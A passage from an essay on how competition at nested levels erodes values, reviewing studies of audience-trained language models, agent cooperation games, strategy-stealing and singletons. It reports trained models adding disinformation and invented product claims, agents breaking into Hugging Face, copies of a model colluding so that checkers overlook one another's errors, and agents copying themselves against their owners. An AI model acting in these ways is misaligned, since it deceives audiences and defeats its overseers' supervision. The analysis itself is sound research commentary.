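In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) studied audiences that could not check what they read. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another model using short biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writer on the winning versions and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

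The trained models won up to 57.5% of contests against their original versions, where 50% would be a tie. Another model checked the messages for harmful content, which increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both methods, though often from a low level. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with the second method.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
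|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. For sales and elections, the paper's summary combines a gain from one trained version with harms from another, so those trade-offs do not describe any single model. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences defined by demographic facts such as age and income, only misrepresentation and populism clearly rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%.

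El and Zou also had no neutral version like the one in the market experiment. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm came from choosing winning messages and how much from further training of any kind.

El and Zou did test whether the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Those people saw only the descriptions. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original product description did not mention. A buyer might notice and complain, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish such inventions.

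Here too, the agent's owner gains and the audience loses, so the agent passes on a pressure that salespeople and candidates already faced. But it may pass on more of that pressure than people do. A manager who wants staff to lie to customers has to find people willing to do it, and some will refuse or tell others. A firm that trains a model to increase sales doesn't have to ask anyone to lie, and its managers may not know that the model's claims are false.

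### Rival teams of the same model

Competition can also make agents more cooperative. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested the combination of repeated play and group rivalry that Efferson and colleagues had studied in people. Six agents using the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in three versions, with five tournaments of each. In the first, without teams, each agent played all the others for personal points. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three, played only the other team, and aimed for a high team score. In the third, they played both teammates and opponents and had both goals. The table shows how often they cooperated.

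| | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when the two were combined, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito cooperated most under team rivalry alone and treated teammates and opponents much the same. It also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it was not playing strategically.

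The instructions may explain much of this. Under the scoring rules the agents saw, two teammates earned their team 6 points if both cooperated, 5 if one did and 2 if neither did. An agent that cared only about the team's score would therefore always cooperate with a teammate. Cooperation also rose in opening rounds, when agents did not know whom they faced, from 27% to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% for Phi4. But two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so the team goal gave it some reason to cooperate with an unidentified opponent. A version with a team goal and no rival team would show whether rivalry itself matters. No agent replaced another in these tournaments, so the results show how agents respond to goals people give them but are not evidence about selection.

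### How agents differ from people and firms

| | People | Firms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How habits spread** | Teaching and imitation | Growth and copied routines | Exact copying, or copying with changes |
| **Time to add another** | About 20 years to raise and educate | Months or years | Seconds for a copy, much longer for a new model |
| **What they share** | Some genes, culture | Some routines and staff | Often the same model, with different instructions |
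| **Who can change them** | Mostly themselves | Owners, managers, governments | Developers and users |

Hendrycks expected AI systems to evolve much faster than people, because they could go through many generations in the time people need for one. But selection can happen only as often as there are new results to compare. If a firm judges its sales agents by yearly profits, it can select among them only once a year, however fast they work. El and Zou's method removes this limit by using simulated customers, which is one reason it is both attractive to a firm and risky.

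Competition between firms can protect cooperation inside them, but faster selection among agents could weaken that protection. In Cooney's model with a threshold of 0.5 for λ, the relative strength of competition between groups, half the population cooperates when λ is 1. If competition inside groups became ten times as fast, λ would fall to 0.1, below the threshold, and cooperation would die out. This applies only where agents can gain at one another's expense inside a firm, for instance if the firm keeps the agents that claim the most credit for shared work.

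Exact copying preserves both good and bad habits. A copy of a careful agent is just as careful, whereas careful engineers may train less careful successors. If all the agents were identical, selection would have nothing to act on. But users keep creating differences by changing the agents' instructions, and in the market experiment such changes alone could bring accuracy to either 94% or 10%.

Copies of a model also share its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Shared genomes help limit conflict among the cells of a body, but Tonini and Galke's results suggest that shared weights are not enough to do the same among agents. Every Qwen3 agent played against copies of the same model, yet they defected in more than two thirds of rounds. A body's cells all depend on the same eggs or sperm to pass on their genes, whereas two copies of a model that work for competing firms have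 no such common interest unless their training or instructions give them one.

If near-identical agents do share an aim, they may cooperate very closely, and not necessarily for the benefit of the firm that runs them. In July 2026 a group of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Close cooperation also makes agents harder to supervise. If a firm uses one copy to check another's work, the checker may make the same mistakes or go along with them.

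### Whether agents make coordination easier

So far, agents seem mainly to pass on competitive pressure from their owners, and to do so more thoroughly than employees would. Training adds some pressure of its own when it spreads habits the developer never wanted. Agents would become a full level of selection if they could keep copying themselves against their owners' wishes, because their success would then no longer depend on being useful to anyone.

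Unlike an employer with its staff, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can also change or withdraw every copy at once, whichever firms are using them. If 5,000 competing firms all used agents from four developers, a rule against deceiving customers might only require those four developers to build it into their models, rather than all 5,000 firms to agree to it.

El and Zou encountered this power when they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages and the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. They could also train Qwen and Llama on election messages, because anyone can download those models, and a developer cannot change or withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded. A pact among the four developers would therefore work only as long as customers preferred their models, despite the limits, to ones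 they could download and retrain.

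## Does nested competition make the loss of values unavoidable in the long run?

Nested competition does not make the loss of values unavoidable, but an agreement can protect a value only among rivals who would gain by keeping it. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes races that every rival would prefer to end from contests in which some values are inherently less competitive.

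### Rivals who do not want to stop

Two countries in an arms race would both rather own fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, but they may find it hard to reach an agreement and keep it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, partly because better technology may make promises easier to trust.

He then imagines rivals he calls locusts, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy lets a traveller reach the next one 1% sooner. Travellers who wanted to use the galaxy, even for something as pointless as making paperclips, could agree not to burn it. Locusts would gain nothing from the agreement, because they want to burn the galaxy and move on. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these two problems clearly enough.

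Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to choose the values that would beat all others. But milder cases are easy to find. Some people will lie to win when others won't, and some never ask whether their methods cause suffering. How far such rivals would get in space depends on physics and warfare that nobody understands yet. One reader of the talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value.

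Ordinary competition can also make people somewhat more like locusts. A company's founders may want growth to pay for something else, but managers who come to want growth for its own sake may expand the company faster. Carlsmith notes that this kind of selection can happen at many levels at once, and doubts that anyone could stop all of it.

### Copying the winning strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason to think good values need not lose. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. For example, someone who wants to build parks can buy the same shares as someone who wants to make paperclips, and they differ only when they spend the money.

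Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups that each compete as well as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99% of the influence. Jessica Taylor first made this argument. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail, but considers it a good enough approximation to plan with.

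One of the failures is that people also care about the present. If the AI starts with 1% of all resources and spends everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total spent on influence. Christiano suggests that the majority could win some of this back, for instance by taxing savers.

Recklessness is another. Imagine two equal rivals, either of whom can take a gamble that has a 55% chance of winning everything and a 45% chance of destroying everything. If neither gambles, each has an even chance of winning. Both value their own victory at 10 and destruction at 0, but the cautious rival values the other's victory at 6 and the reckless one values it at 0. The reckless rival will gamble, because it expects 5.5 from gambling and 5 from holding off. The cautious one can expect 5.5 from gambling first, 3.3 from waiting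 for the other to gamble, and 6 from giving up, so it gives up. The reckless rival therefore wins, even though both had the same gamble available.

### A share kept at home and lost in the world

Nesting adds a further difficulty because people can copy a strategy only with resources they control, and firms and states control much of the rest. An engineer can invest a salary as well as any colleague but cannot redirect the budget of the firm, whose managers have to keep up with other firms.

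Suppose countries A and B each own half of the world's wealth. People who want to protect wildlife own a fifth of A's wealth, and they invest it exactly as other people in A do, intending to spend it on wildlife later. B's government forces everyone to save, so B's wealth grows by 4% a year. A has no such rule, and its wealth grows by 2% a year.

| | Wildlife savers' share of A | A's share of the world | Wildlife savers' share of the world |
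|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **After 50 years** | 20% | 27% | 5.5% |
| **After 100 years** | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |

The savers lose three quarters of their share of the world's wealth, though they lose nothing to their neighbours. They cannot copy the winning strategy with their own resources, as the assumption requires, because B won by passing a law and people with a fifth of A's wealth cannot pass one. Christiano allows for this, writing that strategy-stealing may be possible only at the level of groups. A as a whole was as rich as B at the start and could have matched its saving, but most of its people preferred to spend. The result also depends on B keeping foreign investors out. If the savers could have moved their money to B, their share of the world's wealth would have risen to 13% after 50 years.

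Christiano worries less about institutions than about AI. In his view, a company with 10,000 employees uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends, and it behaves badly mainly because influential people profit from that behavior. He also points out that a majority does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. But to do that, the majority needs a way to act together. For example, most people in the world might want to protect wildlife and still have no say over B's laws.

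AI could make such differences grow faster by speeding up economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If economic growth sped up as much, A's decline in the table would take ten years. They expect countries that neglect safety, the environment or the legal protection of digital beings to pull ahead, which would favour "the least morally conscientious actors". This is selection. They add that more conscientious countries might then lower their standards to keep up, which is incentive pressure. New weapons could also make blackmail more profitable. A government that values its people's lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so it cannot copy a blackmailer who can make that threat credibly.

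### Why so much of value has survived

If competition destroyed values as reliably as these examples suggest, the world should look much worse than it does. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's cases and argues that most communities get most people to do their share, capitalists seldom pay as little as the law allows, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. He thinks pessimists assume perfect competition, in which anyone who won't sacrifice everything else for an advantage must lose to someone who will.

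Perfect competition requires many sellers of identical products, buyers who know everything about the market, and no cost to enter or leave it. *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz's sequel, calls this a useful toy model that never fully holds. When products differ or new firms cannot easily enter, existing firms keep some profit, which they can spend on things other than survival. Mowshowitz adds that people who expect perfect competition can bring it about by giving things up before anyone forces them to. The American mill owners may have done this by insisting on child labour even though many employers said it was worth nothing to them.

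A pessimist can answer that even imperfect competition can eliminate a value if it lasts long enough. Suppose that people who hold the value start as half of a population but leave 1% fewer successors than the others in each generation. Their share falls to 27% after 100 generations and below 0.005% after 1,000. Imperfect competition only delays the loss unless something offsets or reverses the disadvantage.

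In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives two reasons why competition may be unusually weak today. People in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, but if growth in wealth per person eventually stops, population growth could use up the surplus. Technology also changes so quickly that institutions suited to one period seldom have time to displace the rest before the next begins. If technology stopped changing, the best-suited institutions could eventually displace the others. Agriculture may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so over thousands of years they won the fights for territory.

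Mowshowitz replies that very bad systems tend to destroy themselves. People under too much pressure no longer raise children, repair what they depend on or defend shared rules, so the next shock brings the system down. But he concedes that such shocks might not come in a static and technologically advanced future, and that his optimism does not extend to a powerful enough AI. So he and the pessimists disagree more about the present than about the very long run.

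His *Mazes Sequence Summary* also describes a race at a lower level, among managers within an organisation. Those who care most about their own advancement tend to win promotion and spread their values through the organisation, unless others actively oppose them. The organisation then decays, and a new one replaces it. On this account, the economy as a whole stays healthy because competition between organisations removes those that internal competition has ruined. A government that rescues failing organisations would weaken this protection.

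### How much a little unselfishness helps

The simplest models also assume that people care only about themselves, and some critics of Alexander argue that even a modest concern for others would change the outcome. One of Alexander's examples can test this. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and the waste from each costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs its owner $300 a month and saves all the farms together $1,000. A selfish owner would save only $1 by using a filter, so doesn't use one. An owner who values a dollar of someone else's money at 5 cents counts the benefit as about $51, still far less than $300. Only owners who value it at about 30 cents or more will pay for a filter without an agreement.

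Slight unselfishness is more useful for enforcing an agreement, once people have managed to make one. Suppose the owners have all promised to use filters, and reporting a cheat costs $20 in time and trouble but makes the cheat comply for a month. A selfish owner gains only $1 from that compliance, so he doesn't report. An owner who values others' money at 5 cents on the dollar counts the benefit as about $36, after allowing for what the cheat loses, so he does.

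The pessimist would reply that farmers who report cheats pay $20 that the others save, so they may slowly fall behind. Concern for others also tends to weaken from one level to the next, as it did in Efferson and colleagues' experiment in Papua New Guinea, so fish farmers who protect one another's profits may still ignore a village downstream. The farmers can reduce the first problem by sharing the cost of enforcement, for instance by paying an inspector, but the second requires a rule that covers the village too.

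### The problem of the top level

A decaying company can lose its customers to a better one, and a badly run state can lose people and wealth to its neighbours, but a badly run world has no rival to replace it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) considers a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

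A singleton could end arms races and stop a wasteful race to settle space. It could also change which traits spread, for instance by taxing those who expand at others' expense, with or without their consent. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that if evolution would by default lead to disaster, people could avoid it in the long term only by taking control of their own evolution, which would require a singleton.

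The greatest danger is that the singleton might be bad. When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom notes that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton, and that better surveillance could make such a singleton permanently stable. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a ruler with automated armies and officials would need few human supporters. Such a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of a model it knew to be loyal.

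A singleton would also leave the lower levels of competition in place. In the Price equation, it would remove the term for selection between the largest units but not the terms for selection inside them. Its officials would still compete for promotion, and if the most ambitious kept winning, no outside rival would punish the resulting decay. The singleton could guard against this by fixing its values at the start, but it would then have trouble correcting any mistake in them.

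As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton keep a variety of societies within it. Regions could then learn from one another, and people could leave the worst of them, while the singleton decided which kinds of competition to allow. Poultry breeders made a similar choice when they had coops compete on egg production. Variety protects the regions from one another's mistakes, but it corrects the singleton's mistakes only if the regions have some power over the singleton.

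### Treaties and strong defences

Assadi sees two other ways to keep competition from deciding the future: strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

The naval treaties between the world wars failed once Japan decided to leave, so a lasting treaty would need a way to keep its members from leaving. Assadi describes a proposal for countries to deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an environmental treaty. Someone all the countries trust would have to hold the money. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using AI delegates that could discuss each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else.

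But each side would have to trust the machines. Assadi recounts a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software to check that a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The code had to look legitimate while hiding a way to cheat. The winning program would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Treaties that machines enforced for ever would also share one of the singleton's dangers, because they could remain in force after every party regretted them.

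If defence is easy enough, rivals can ignore one another without a treaty. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them. Wealth is also an imperfect measure of safety. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. In the earlier example, even with 13% of the world's wealth, country A might keep its wildlife if nobody could invade it. People could even compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe and then turn to what they valued, as long as the competition had not changed their values.

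But a strong defence protects states only from one another. A secure government can safely require two months of testing, but its firms will still oppose the rule if it makes them lose customers, and the government may give in. Weapons that protect a small state could also help a reckless one blackmail the rest.

Assadi uses these conditions to set a minimum probability for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that strong coordination would then fail too, and a 50% chance that defenders would then have no strong advantage. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the probability is at least 12.5%. For this minimum to fall below 1%, three equal chances would each have to be about 21% or less. The true figure could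 be higher, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth can support life.

Such a future might still have some value. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with such intelligence. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. Locusts might also cooperate with those who could help them in return, but competition would give them no reason to care for the weak.
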